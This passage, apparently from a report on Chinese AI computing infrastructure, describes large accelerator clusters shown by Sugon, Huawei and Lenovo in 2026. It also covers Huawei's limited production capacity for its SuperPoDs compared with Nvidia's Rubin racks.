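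Other Chinese companies are building large systems too. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that Sugon showed a cluster of 100,000 AI cards at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, where Huawei and Lenovo also showed large machines. Huawei has reduced the size of its largest planned cluster from more than a million Ascend 960s, announced in 2025, to a maximum of 512,000 by September 2026.

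Huawei also can't build many of these machines yet. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only 39 full-size SuperPoDs. By Xu's comparison, those machines would have about as much computing power as 260 of Nvidia's Rubin racks, which together contain fewer than 19,000 chips.
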